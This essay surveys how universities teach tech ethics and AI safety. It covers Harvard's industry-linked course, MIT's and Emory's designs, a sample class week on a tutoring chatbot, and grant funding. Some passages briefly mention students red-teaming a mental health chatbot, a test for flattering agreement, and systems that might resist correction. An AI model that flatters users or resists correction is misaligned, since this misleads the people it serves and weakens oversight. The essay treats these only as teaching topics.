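- **OpenAI:** Ziad Reslan, Ronnie Chatterji, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao
- **Anthropic:** Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr and Jack Lindsey
- **Google DeepMind:** Neel Nanda
- **Independent safety organizations:** Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research

Eight of the ten worked for one of three AI companies, and the schedule gave none of them a university affiliation.

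In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak explained that he was trying to find a range of speakers so that students would not get only OpenAI's perspective. But people at OpenAI accepted his invitations more often, and he had a better sense of which of them would suit the class. He didn't rely entirely on guests because he wanted to avoid "canned talks" and have each lecture build on the last. When a reader expressed surprise that outside speakers were hard to get, he listed seven he had already confirmed.

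Accounts differ on how much the guests taught. Early in the term, Barak wrote that he was teaching most lectures himself. The head teaching fellow, Roy Rinberg, recalls in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that most lectures relied heavily on guests. The published schedule had named guests for five of the 13 meetings.

### Expertise and conflict of interest

Industry ties gave the class access that most universities can't offer. Students questioned the researchers whose work they were reading, and several said in Harvard's evaluation that the guests were the best part. When students wrote their own rules for how a model should behave, Barak said the discussion might influence his thinking about changes to OpenAI's published rules. Students in an ethics seminar can also write a good critique of a chatbot's rules, but their teacher can rarely take it to the company.

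The same arrangement is awkward for a student who thinks the company shouldn't have written the rules at all, because her teacher works there, some of the visitors might one day interview her for a job, and a camera is running. Of the 32 students who answered a question about their plans, 18 said the course had affected their studies or job plans "very much so" or "quite a bit", so some had a practical reason to make a good impression.

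The evaluation contains little sign that students felt silenced, and 27 of the 29 who answered felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But students had to do a research assignment in August to get in, so anyone who thought the whole field was industry public relations probably didn't enroll. One student complained that Barak kept mentioning critics of AI's climate impact, with whom he partly disagrees, but never let the class debate their arguments. The complaint that the course treated industry safety work "as gospel" came with a request for more time to challenge the guests.

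Students can learn from disclosure where a bias might come from, and speakers from rival companies can correct a bias toward OpenAI in particular. Neither does much to counter an assumption that all the companies share, such as that they should be building these systems as long as they are careful. A commenter on Rinberg's post worried that courses this close to OpenAI would dismiss the danger of its stated plan to build AI that can improve itself. The course had a session on recursive self-improvement in 2025, but the schedule listed no guest for it.

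That changed in 2026. According to Barak's posted lecture notes, the guests for that topic were Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI before writing *AI 2027*, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones spoke the following week. Carlini returned, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke at the sixth lecture. The group was wider than in 2025, at least over the first six weeks. None of these guests is known for arguing that worry about catastrophe distracts from present harms, though inviting someone like Bender would add that view.

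The gaps also reflect whom a machine learning researcher knows. In *Call for suggestions*, Barak hoped to learn from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control as well as software security. Only software security clearly appeared on the 2025 schedule, in a session with two guests from Anthropic. A drug regulator would have had experience telling a company that its product isn't ready, and no stake in any AI lab.

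The guest lecturers for the University of Oxford's week-long course in October 2025 were Yoshua Bengio of Mila and LawZero, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and two people from Google DeepMind. One of those two, Nanda, was on Harvard's schedule three weeks later, so the circle of speakers is fairly small. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, a short lecture, sometimes by a guest, usually leads into a student debate, and debates make up 35 percent of the grade. Debate seems the better protection, because students who are graded on arguing against a paper don't need to be brave to do it.

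### A philosopher's safety course

A teacher can also be one-sided without working for the industry. In fall 2023, a philosopher with training in AI safety and STS taught a 15-week course on AI risk to students whose majors ranged from computer science to psychology. The department set the title, "Philosophy and the Challenge of the Future", but let the instructor choose the focus, so the course could fill an ordinary slot in the philosophy program.

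The teacher wanted to combine philosophy, AI safety and STS instead of copying Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals. The class spent three weeks on what AI is and what it can do, and four on the stakes, the risks, superintelligence and how people and machines interact. Two weeks covered the basics of safety, including the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Later weeks dealt with consciousness, the ethics of high-risk technologies and whether we owe anything to the future. The last two weeks were on technical alignment and governance.

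Philosophy clearly had the largest share. It adds ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, a philosophical claim that a student could train models for a whole term without examining. STS is the hardest of the three to find in the weekly titles, none of which mentions work, discrimination or corporate power.

When the teacher posted the syllabus online, one reader wanted more on technical alignment, forecasting and governance, and less from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Another noticed that nearly all the required reading came from that movement and the online community around it, and worried that students would not be able to tell an undisputed fact from the teacher's best guess. Others suggested assigning skeptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun. These criticisms resemble the "gospel" complaint at Harvard even though no employer was involved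 here, because teachers assign what the people they trust are reading.

### What the arrangements cost

Co-teaching, in which two teachers share a course, costs the most per class. If both attend all 36 hours of a course the length of CS 2881R, the university either pays for 72 hours of teaching or gives each teacher half credit for more than half the work. Students get to see two experts disagree, which is hard to get any other way. MIT has paired instructors like this.

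Guest lecturers add little to salary costs, and Barak found that remote guest lectures worked better than he had feared, because the students were all in one room and he could carry a microphone to them. The burden falls on the staff who run the course. At Harvard, a professor and four teaching fellows ran it for about 70 students, and Rinberg reports spending a great deal of time on it. Some students thought that one teaching fellow had done most of the work on assignments. Barak also offered about $500 for experiments in each of roughly 23 final projects, or up to $11,500 in total, though most groups spent much less. Rinberg thinks a similar course would work well without famous guests, which would make it possible at universities where no professor has a job at an AI company.

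Visiting philosophers cost more than other guests. If each of Harvard's 24 modules takes one 75-minute class, a staff of up to five teaches 30 hours of modules a year, fewer than in a single course like CS 2881R. The comparison is rough because the staff also do research and other teaching. Most of the money pays for fitting ethics to 24 different subjects and for reaching students who would never choose an ethics course.

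**Training the technical teacher.** In what Basl and colleagues call "train-the-trainers" programs, an ethics expert helps write the material and a member of the computer science staff teaches it. This approach takes the least expert time per class, since one expert's work can serve several courses, and Harvard, Stanford and Toronto already have collections of modules for others to use. If a student raises an objection that isn't in the notes, though, a philosopher has probably heard it before, but a security lecturer may not have an answer. Raji and colleagues would presumably call this lecturer another "ethical unicorn", a technical person expected to handle the ethics as well. The method suits modules that end in a calculation or a list of affected people better than ones that depend on open argument.

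Raji and colleagues suggest running two departments' existing courses at the same time and having their students do a project together, which needs no new staff. Berkeley's computer science and history students could audit one system together, with the historians finding out why an agency bought it and the computer scientists testing what it does. Each teacher would keep a normal course and normal credit, but the two departments would have to agree on a time slot, a deadline and how to grade a project that neither teacher can fully judge.

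## Courses that teach both subjects together

Some universities teach tech ethics and AI safety in one course. Nobody seems to have counted these courses, but the published syllabi fall fairly easily into three groups. Some teachers add a class on safety late in an ethics course, some cover ethics and safety in separate weeks of the same term, and others teach one method that students apply to both kinds of problems.

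### A safety class added late

Emory University's CS 512 is a graduate ethics course with one lesson on safety, "AI Safety and Alignment," which is the 15th of 26. As Gichoya and Ho explain in *Ethics of Computing and AI* (2026), students start with ethical theories and then study fairness, privacy, intellectual property, accountability, sustainability, autonomy and the business of software.

That lesson, the fifteenth, has a good assignment in which groups of students red-team a mental health AI. Gichoya and Ho use medical ethics as the model for the whole course, and it gives the students a standard to test the AI against. A group could, for example, pose as a patient who wants the chatbot to agree that she no longer needs her medication. Doctors have long had to weigh a patient's right to decide against the duty to prevent harm, so the group can work out what a good answer would be before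 it sees the chatbot's. Weichert's students had no such standard for their jailbreaking, which may be one reason their policy proposals were thin.

The timing is less good, because students propose their final projects around lesson 11, before they have studied safety. Gichoya and Ho teach data consent in lesson 7 and return to it in lesson 17, but safety gets no second lesson unless a group picks it for one of the six student-led discussions. Red teaming also covers only part of safety. It can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not what happens when a more capable system resists correction.

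A guest lecture can leave even less room for the subject. Aryeh Englander, who worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, asked for help on the Effective Altruism Forum after a professor invited him to speak about "AI apocalypse" scenarios. The two-hour lecture would probably be the last class of an AI ethics course for graduate engineers. Englander had not attended the earlier classes and had little time to prepare. He could assign only a short reading beforehand and expected no homework afterward.

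So the students would hear the most alarming claim of the term from a visitor on the last day, with no later class in which to challenge it. The professor had already taught privacy, bias, autonomous weapons and races to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts corners because the others do. The class on races to the bottom was the obvious place to introduce AI safety, since many safety researchers fear that AI companies will cut testing for the same reason. Inviting the guest a week earlier would also have helped, because the professor could then have used the last class to discuss whether the students believed the guest.

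Alignment teachers make the same mistake in reverse. In the schedule for the University of Utah's fall 2023 course *Human-AI Alignment*, class 24 covers ethics, after many sessions on how machines learn from human demonstrations and corrections. Class 25, the last before Thanksgiving, covers existential risk, after students have handed in their project proposals. Existential risk comes as late in an alignment course as in an ethics course, which is a little surprising, but most of the technical work on learning from people doesn't depend on it.

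### Topics side by side

MIT's Ethics of Computing gives both subjects substantial time. The philosopher Caspar Hare had the idea for the course while he was an associate dean and recruited the philosopher Brad Skow and the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama, who first taught it in fall 2024. According to MIT's *Bridging philosophy and AI to explore computing ethics* (2025), Skow and Solar-Lezama lectured on alternate days, attended each other's lectures and adjusted their next classes in response. Students also met in smaller sessions with graduate students from philosophy or computer science.

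The term started with a unit on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, which included free will, decisions under uncertainty, and regulation. The next unit was longer and covered the internet and the social effects of technical decisions. The last part dealt with privacy, bias, and free speech.

In one session, Solar-Lezama asked how to make a machine do "what we want, and only what we want", and told the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost the people he loved. He then went through the history of programming, including software from the late 1990s that took teams of engineers years to build and required an 800-page document. This history makes the Midas problem more familiar, because programmers have always had to choose between spelling out a request in great detail and leaving gaps for the machine to fill. A one-line request to a chatbot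 leaves many gaps.

Skow spent a session on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Students had to decide whether ProPublica's article justified two conclusions, that COMPAS was biased and that courts should stop using it. Skow distinguished substantive fairness, which concerns outcomes, from procedural fairness, much as Northeastern's hiring module does, and then introduced fairness criteria that conflict. Separating the two conclusions is useful because courts might have reason to keep a biased tool that is fairer than the judges it advises, or to reject an unbiased one.

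The design also brings together students who would otherwise take different courses. Alek Westover, who was studying mathematics and computer science, enrolled because he wanted to think about where AI would be in five years. He wondered whether people should pay a salary to AI agents that could do any human job. Caitlin Ogoe called herself a technology skeptic and hoped to become a lawyer regulating matters such as bias. Neither Washington's CSE 480 nor Harvard's CS 2881R seems likely to have attracted both of them.

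The only account of how the course went is MIT's own article, which quotes three students and reports no survey. It suggests a weakness in the design. The unit on AI risk came first and the lectures on bias came near the end, so students could easily treat them as separate short courses. The final paper also let students draw on only one of the two. Titus Roesler wrote his on who is to blame when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, which he could do without using anything from the first unit. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the same pattern among researchers "compartmentalized coexistence".

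Skow's distinction between substantive and procedural fairness could connect the units. Suppose a company believes that its next model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and will otherwise make nearly everyone richer. Someone who cares about substantive fairness would ask who gets the riches and who is most exposed to the catastrophe. Someone who cares about procedural fairness would object, even if the gamble paid off, that the company never asked the people it put at risk. A final paper could require students to make such connections themselves by applying an idea from one unit to a case from another.

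### How MIT's list of topics changed

The topics and teachers have since changed. The table compares the fall 2024 entry in MIT's *Who's Teaching What* with the current listing, MIT's *Ethics of Computing*.

| | Topics |
|---|---|
| In both | AI alignment; bias and fairness; privacy |
| Only in 2024 | Existential risk; effective accelerationism; the history of transformative technologies; digital property; free speech, disinformation and polarization |
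| Only in the current listing | Monoculture in AI systems; digital surveillance; companies' model specifications and constitutions |

The course has moved away from debating humanity's far future, including existential risk and effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want AI to develop as fast as possible. It now focuses more on model specifications and constitutions, the written rules that companies publish for their chatbots. Students can read these rules line by line and check whether the chatbots comply.

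MIT gives no reason for the change, but it may be mostly due to new instructors. Brian Hedden, one of the two current instructors, holds a joint post in philosophy and in electrical engineering and computer science, according to MIT's *The crucial human component in computing and AI*. The other, Manish Raghavan, belongs to both the management school and the computing department. A short list may also leave out subjects that the instructors still cover under "alignment".

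A similar change took place at Georgia Tech within a few months. The first syllabus for Biddle's fall 2026 course, *AI Ethics & Policy* (Biddle, 2026), listed the risks of AI as privacy harms, human rights violations, injustice, alienation "and – according to some – human extinction". The August version left out alienation and extinction and added threats to democracy. These are only two courses, and other teachers still cover existential risk. A February 2026 class at the University of Michigan was titled "AI Safety and existential threats".

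A combined course loses something if it drops the topic of extinction altogether, since ethics students are well prepared to answer what risk a company may impose on everyone. Studying model specifications could restore part of the topic. A class can ask what the rules should say about a system that an operator wants to switch off, and who should be able to change those rules.

Monoculture connects the two subjects better than anything in the 2024 list. Suppose ten employers use ten different hiring tools, each of which wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. If the tools' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is about one in 10 million. If all ten employers use the same tool, the chance is one in five, and an applicant it wrongly rejects can't get a job at any of them. Safety engineers have the same worry about layered safeguards, because ten filters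 built on one model may all miss the same attack.

### Units that never meet

The Michigan course shows how easily a schedule can separate related topics. In the University of Michigan (2026) plan, students start with philosophical ethics, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the evolution of cooperation, and then have units on autonomous vehicles, surveillance and algorithmic bias. The class on existential threats ends the vehicle unit, right after a guest lecture by Philip Koopman on the safety of self-driving cars and two days before a class on privacy.

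Koopman's lecture leads sensibly into existential threats, because both are about systems that fail in ways their makers did not test for. But a car is a poor guide to a system that might pursue its own goals, and the third class was more useful preparation. It covered the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two AI companies deciding whether to delay a launch for safety tests may be in that position. A teacher would have to remind students of the dilemma, though, since they had learned it about a month earlier.

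Some assignments combine topics from different units without much effort from the teacher. David Evans planned a spring 2026 course at the University of Virginia on fairness, privacy, copyright, robustness, safety and economic disruption. In the preliminary syllabus, a semester-long team project counts for 40 percent of the grade, and teams of two to four also lead discussions of the week's news. A single news story can involve several units. For example, a class that discussed the withdrawal of a flattering chatbot would have to consider training, user harm and commercial pressure in one session, whatever topic was scheduled that week.

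### One method for both

Phan Xuan Tan and Eiji Kamioka teach a seven-week course at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo that uses one method throughout. Students name a risk, work out who it would affect, choose a test, decide in advance what result would count as a pass, and propose a remedy. The method works on problems from both tech ethics and AI safety, as these two invented plans show.

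| Step | A tool that ranks job applicants | A chatbot that tutors students |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Ranks women below equally qualified men | Tells students that wrong answers are right |
| People affected | Applicants, employers | Students, teachers |
| Test | Submit 200 résumés twice, changing only the name | Submit 200 wrong answers with great confidence |
| Pass mark | Rank changes in fewer than 4 cases | Agrees in fewer than 4 cases |
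| Remedy | Hide names, then test again | Change the reward signal, then test again |

A student who has written either the fairness audit in the left-hand column or the alignment test in the right-hand column can write the other.

The course met for three and a half hours every Wednesday morning. After up to 100 minutes of lectures or invited talks, groups of five or six worked on a problem for an hour, presented their answers and questioned each other. The first two weeks covered machine learning and basic generative models. Alignment took up most of the rest, including a talk on *corrigibility*, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. The final project and presentation counted for half the grade, the midterm presentation for 30 percent and attendance for 20.

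The course had no programming labs because the students' backgrounds ranged from doctoral research to undergraduate exchange programs. Students therefore planned tests but didn't have to run them. This makes the course cheap to run and open to many people, but students may miss problems that appear only when a test is run. For example, a student who submits the 200 wrong answers will find that some of the chatbot's replies neither agree with the answer nor correct it, and will have to decide how to count them. One group took its project further and published it as a workshop paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

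Of the 35 students enrolled in 2024, 19 answered a survey at the end. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal for "ethics and safety reasoning", and average satisfaction was 4.21 out of 5. Sixteen also said this about the goal for machine learning basics, and 16 about the goal for the range of AI applications. For each of the three goals, two students said they had not achieved it at all. Because the answers to the three questions were nearly the same, students may only have been reporting whether they liked the course. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was voluntary and that they did not test students before or after the course.

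Some students wanted coding, or at least demonstrations, and some thought there were too many guest lectures. The teachers plan to show demonstrations of five to eight minutes, invite fewer speakers and have groups work through one case from start to finish.

### One vocabulary swallowing the other

Tan and colleagues say that safety education complements AI ethics but is distinct from it, because ethics "focuses on values, norms, and societal implications". Yet their list of present-day risks includes bias, unfairness and leaks of private data, which ethics teachers have covered for decades. The survey covered ethics and safety in a single question, so its results can't show whether students learned one, the other or both.

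When a teacher treats unfairness as a fault to test for, students learn to find unfair outputs but may never argue, as Skow's students did, about what fairness requires. Likewise, a tool could pass the résumé test in the table and still reject everyone who took two years off to care for a parent.

Courses built around evaluating models tend to leave out topics that can't be tested that way. Tan and colleagues reproduce a 2021 survey in which 58 percent of Japanese students named unemployment as their moral concern about AI, far more than named any other, but no session title in the seven-week plan mentions work. No one can measure unemployment by sending prompts to a model, so it has no natural place in such a course.

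Course titles can hide this kind of narrowing. In the schedule for KAIST's *AI Ethics* (2026), the safety class is subtitled "toxicity, jailbreak", which leaves out most of what alignment researchers worry about. The seminar *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* offers a technical foundation for "complying with AI ethics" that covers fairness, robustness, privacy, interpretability and safety, much as a course on trustworthy machine learning would. The word "complying" implies that somebody else has already settled what ethics requires.

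Ethics can also crowd out safety. Biddle's students at Georgia Tech spend the last part of the course on an ethical analysis of one AI application, which counts for 35 percent of the grade. The assignment suits topics such as a hiring tool or a surveillance camera. A student worried about a race between companies or a general loss of control over AI would probably have to choose another topic, because neither is a feature of any one application.

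### A sample week on one problem

One way to keep both vocabularies is to give the class a problem that needs both. In MIT's course on the foundations of alignment, Bernardo Zacka and Bailey Flanigan spend the whole term on one such problem, how to find out what people value and build it into AI. Both teachers have posts in political science, and Flanigan also has one in computing. Students write short response papers, as in a seminar, and solve problem sets, as in an engineering course. A teacher who has only one week can still build it around a shared problem.

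Suppose a university is about to give every student a tutoring chatbot. If a student asks it at 11 p.m. for the finished solution to an assignment due at midnight, it could give her the solution or a hint. Whose preferences should it follow? She wants the solution tonight, but during the exam she may wish she had received the hint. Her classmates, her professor and the university that pays for the chatbot also have preferences.

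Before the reading, each of 30 students votes on the two answers twice, first as the person asking tonight and then as someone choosing a policy for the whole university. Suppose 21 choose the solution for themselves but only 12 choose it as a policy. Scores fitted to the first votes would favor the solution by 0.85, the natural logarithm of 21 ÷ 9. Scores fitted to the second would favor the hint by 0.41. The raters and the answers are the same, but the two reward models would push the chatbot in opposite directions. Few students will have thought about what question a company asks its raters.

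**Then they look at who voted for what.** Suppose six of the 30 students have evening jobs, and five of those six chose the solution as the policy, along with seven of the other 24. If each evening worker's vote counts *w* times, the solution gets 7 + 5*w* votes and the hint gets 17 + *w*, so they tie when *w* is 2.5. Students can now argue about whether anything justifies a weight above 2.5. Giving the two groups equal total weight would make *w* 4, and the solution would win. A careful student will add that five out of six could be luck, since six coin tosses come up heads at least five times about 11 percent of the time. Another may notice that if all six had voted the same way, publishing the group's total would have revealed how each of them voted.

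The reading can be short. In their Stanford course *How to make a moral agent*, Moore and Gottlieb (2026) assign a nine-page chapter on value alignment by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, and ten pages on *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. That idea will be useful to students who have just voted in two different ways. The optional reading includes *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which covers how hard preferences are to measure. At 44 pages it is too long for one night, but one section would be enough.

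An online Harvard Kennedy School class on alignment presents two ways for people to agree on values, either by making choices case by case or by defining principles. The vote was the first way. For the second, each group writes a one-sentence rule for the tutor, adds it to a chatbot's instructions and sends ten late-night requests, including some in which the student says she is ill or has the professor's permission. The group records how often the rule holds and whether the failures come from the chatbot or the wording. For example, if the rule is "help students learn" and the chatbot gives a fully explained solution, it's hard to say that the chatbot disobeyed.

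The last class covers a debate about which values AI systems should follow. Korinek and Balwit argue that Arrow's theorem leaves room for partial success. They suggest that AI systems should follow the values people share and respect people's fundamental rights where they can't agree. Reddy describes an objection based on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that giving several people control over their own private matters can conflict with the rule that society should not choose an outcome when everyone prefers a different one.

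A small example shows the conflict. As a trial, the university will allow full solutions on Ana's account, on Ben's, or on neither. Ana thinks full solutions harm learning, so her first choice is neither account. If one must have them, she would rather it be hers, because she trusts herself not to use them. Ben thinks Ana works too hard. His first choice is her account, his second is his own, and his last is neither.

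If Ana and Ben each control their own account, Ana turns the solutions off and Ben turns them on. Only Ben's account then has them, though both would prefer that only Ana's did.

Many students will suggest solving this by ignoring people's preferences about other people's accounts. The teacher can then point out that the raters who train chatbots mostly judge answers to strangers' questions. A student who would ignore Ana's opinion about Ben's account has to explain why a paid rater's opinion about it should count. One possible reply is that a rater's job is to judge quality, not to run Ben's life, but the class has just seen how easily people mix the two when they vote on the late-night request.

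At the end of class, the students vote again on the policy. A large change would suggest that the first vote differed from their considered views, though it might also mean that a few confident speakers had swayed the others. For homework, each student writes two pages to the university saying whose votes should count and how much, what the chatbot did in the tests, and who should be able to change the rule. The teacher can mark the arithmetic right or wrong and judge the argument by how well it answers the best objection from class.

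The week needs a chatbot, a spreadsheet and a teacher who is comfortable teaching logarithms and leading discussions where students disagree, or two teachers sharing the job. The problem doesn't teach students about loss of control, because the university can switch off its tutor at any time. To cover that topic, a class could consider a hospital that has let one AI system run its drug orders, staff schedules and records for so long that nobody remembers how to work without it. Some students would estimate how long a safe shutdown would take, and others would decide which patients should bear the risk during it.

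## Competition for money, posts and students

A department that teaches ethics and safety separately, rather than in a joint course like MIT's, needs two slots in the timetable, two sets of teachers and enough students for both. The two kinds of program could therefore compete for grants, faculty posts, space in a crowded degree and students' time. Where a department requires a course in responsible AI, they could also compete to have their own courses count towards it. People who say that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms often assume that this competition is already happening, but hardly anyone has measured it.

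### Money for responsible computing

The best-known grants for teaching ethics in computing courses come from a competition that the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, started in 2018. Mozilla and three other funders offered up to $3.5 million, according to Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science*. The first 17 winners shared $2.4 million in 2019. Some planned to bring philosophers into computing classes, and some planned "red teams" to look for social harms in students' projects, according to Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*.

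The table covers the three American rounds. Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge* gives the total for the first, and the foundation's *Mozilla Announces 15 New Responsible Computing Challenge Awardees in the US* (2023) gives the total for the second. The foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity* gives the terms of the third, up to $125,000 per university over two years.

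| Round | Awards | Winners | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | $3.5 million | 17 in the first stage | 4 |
| 2023 | $2.2 million | 15 | 7 |
| 2026 | up to $1.25 million | 10 planned | 2 |

Each round of Mozilla's grants is smaller than the one before. (Universities in Kenya and India have also won up to $1.2 million since 2022.) One of the seven funders in 2023 was the US Agency for International Development, which the government shut down in 2025. Mozilla now marks only the Mellon Foundation as a current funder. Federal cuts explain little of this change, because the other four funders no longer marked as current are private.

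Mozilla's rules also influence what departments teach. A new stand-alone ethics course doesn't qualify unless the department ties it into the rest of the curriculum, and every project must involve a local community organization. The rules don't exclude AI safety, so a course on alignment could probably qualify if it brought in the humanities or social sciences.

Other foundations have paid for related work. In 2019 a network of universities used money from the Ford Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and New America to give out 27 grants totaling $3 million, according to Campus Technology's *Grants Fund Higher Ed Projects Using Technology for Public Good* (2019). More recently, ten foundations pooled money for AI in the public interest under the name Humanity AI, and Granted AI describes their plan for a $10 million open call in summer 2026.

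Federal money has been less steady. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic computing research, paid for Harvard's work helping nine Hispanic-serving institutions pilot ethics programs on AI, the Harvard Gazette reports. In March 2025 the University of Rochester (2025) listed federal grants for its researchers, including up to $750,000 from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) for centers on the ethics and social effects of AI. It also listed 2024 as the last deadline for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an NSF program for safety research.

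Weeks later the NSF and the NEH began canceling grants, and each canceled more than a thousand. Courts have since restored some of them. Nobody seems to have worked out how much funding computing ethics lost, but many of the canceled NSF grants were about diversity or misinformation, which are much closer to tech ethics than to alignment.

### Money for AI safety

The sums on the safety side are far larger. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, estimates each funder's AI safety spending. These are six of the largest.

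| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

Some of these figures are guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview doubles what it moved in the first half of the year, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other.

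Mozilla's competition has awarded or offered about $8.2 million since 2018. Coefficient Giving spent roughly that much on AI safety every week in 2025, and its technical safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The figures aren't quite comparable, because Mozilla's money is all for teaching, while most safety money pays for research, policy work and independent organizations.

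Universities mostly receive safety money as research grants to particular professors. In December 2025 two professors in Canada won $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer (University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025)). Three at Ohio State won $500,000 from Schmidt Sciences (Ohio State University's *Event Recap*). Some grants are also meant to build up the field. Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* records $885,000 over two years, from December 2024, for work led by the philosopher Christian Tarsney and the computer scientist Brad Knox. When Open Philanthropy backed a safety center at Berkeley in 2016, it expected the center to make safety research easier. It suggested topics that would also have suited a philosophy department, such as what "health" means in a machine's goals and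 how to trade off one person's interests against another's.

Student groups get much smaller amounts. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its program for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains organizers. Kairos gives each new group $500 for expenses such as food and room bookings, then longer-term funding based on a budget that the organizers draft with a mentor. Some graduate organizers may also get a stipend. By comparison, an ethics teacher can apply to Mozilla for $125,000. AI safety has more money overall than tech ethics, but it isn't clear that it has more for courses.

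Schmidt Futures helped start Mozilla's competition. Mozilla lists it as a past funder and says it is now Schmidt Sciences, which launched a $10 million program for safety research in 2025. This is the closest case to a funder leaving ethics teaching for AI safety, but it may be weak evidence of such a move, because Schmidt's share of Mozilla's awards isn't public and research and teaching often come out of different budgets.

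Critics object to the safety funders' beliefs as well as their wealth. Some scholars trace early AI safety to effective altruism, longtermism and the online rationalist movement, and argue that it shut out people who didn't share those views. Ethics funders have outlooks too. Mozilla, for example, includes "subversion" among the themes it suggests to applicants. The concentration of the money seems the more serious problem. Coefficient gave more than six times as much as the next-largest funder in 2025, and most of the money came from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. A researcher it turns down has few other places to ask for a similar sum.

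### Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon University has a safety center, a student safety group, ethics faculty and courses on responsible AI, so rivalry between the two traditions should be fairly easy to find there.

Coefficient Giving funds the center, Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI), whose researchers study problems they expect from future systems. CoRe Safe AI's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* warns that looking only at today's systems "risks taking our attention away" from what comes later. This reverses the argument that concern about future systems distracts from present harms, and some ethics colleagues across campus would presumably dispute the warning.

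The center's site also directs visitors to a student group, the Carnegie Mellon AI Safety Initiative, which runs introductory programs on alignment and governance and a reading group for people who have finished either. Its research scholars work on set projects with doctoral students as mentors. These activities are outside the degree, so they do not displace an ethics course, but they do take up students' evenings.

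On the ethics side, the university's responsible AI initiative includes Rayid Ghani, who builds AI systems with government agencies and nonprofits, and Hoda Heidari, who turns ideas of unfairness into measurable quantities (Carnegie Mellon University). An endowment from the law firm K&L Gates supports doctoral students who study the ethics and policy of AI. In 2023 it funded four, including one from a program in logic and computation (Carnegie Mellon University, *New K&L Gates Presidential Fellows To Further Research on Responsible AI*).

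The two sides share at least one prominent person. Vincent Conitzer, who led the paper arguing that social choice should guide alignment, has served on the responsible AI initiative's advisory council and interim leadership. The university announced his hiring under the headline *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, and he has also led technical work at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Yet in Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*, he says he cares about existential safety because he fears that AI systems which each pursue their own goals will fall into traps like the Prisoner's Dilemma. His laboratory, which studies how AI agents can cooperate, received $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research (CAIF's *Announcements*). The Center is now called Macroscopic.

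The university filled an ethics post with a safety researcher. Whether this counts as sharing or as one field replacing the other depends on what the university would otherwise have done with the post, which outsiders can't know.

Some AI safety grants also support work relevant to tech ethics. Open Philanthropy gave $266,805 to Hong Shen and Fei Fang to catalog what people use language models for (Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University LLM Use Case Database*). It gave another $547,452 to Graham Neubig to test how well AI agents do the web tasks of software engineers, managers and accountants (Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*). Both grants came from its budget for the risks of advanced AI, but Neubig's results would also be useful to people worried about lost jobs.

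The courses teach the subjects together under the heading of responsibility. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning in Production* (2026), offered since 2019, responsible AI means safety, security, fairness and explainability. Hanan Hibshi's Secure and Responsible AI, new in spring 2026, draws its scenarios from fields such as health care and finance (Lybrand, 2026, *Assistant Teaching Professor Hanan Hibshi is Giving Students the Confidence to Work*). In courses like these, "safety" probably refers more to keeping a product from hurting its users than to keeping control of a very capable system. A separate course covers the ethical, social and policy questions that machine learning raises in hiring, lending and criminal justice.

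At Carnegie Mellon, the two traditions therefore seem to overlap more than they compete. But this evidence comes from public pages, which exist partly to attract students and donors and would not show whether a department had passed over an ethics candidate to hire a safety one.

### "Money and presence"

*Studying People to Study AI*, an August 2026 study, contains some evidence of an imbalance. A team mostly at the University of Toronto surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. One interviewee, a governance researcher with more than ten years' experience, said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

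The researcher was talking not about a university but about a conference that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI had set up to bring the two communities together. Some people there felt that it still leaned toward safety. An observer of the association's first conference, in 2025, had already noted that it mainly gathered people committed to AI safety (Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25*), so it is unsurprising that safety groups were conspicuous.

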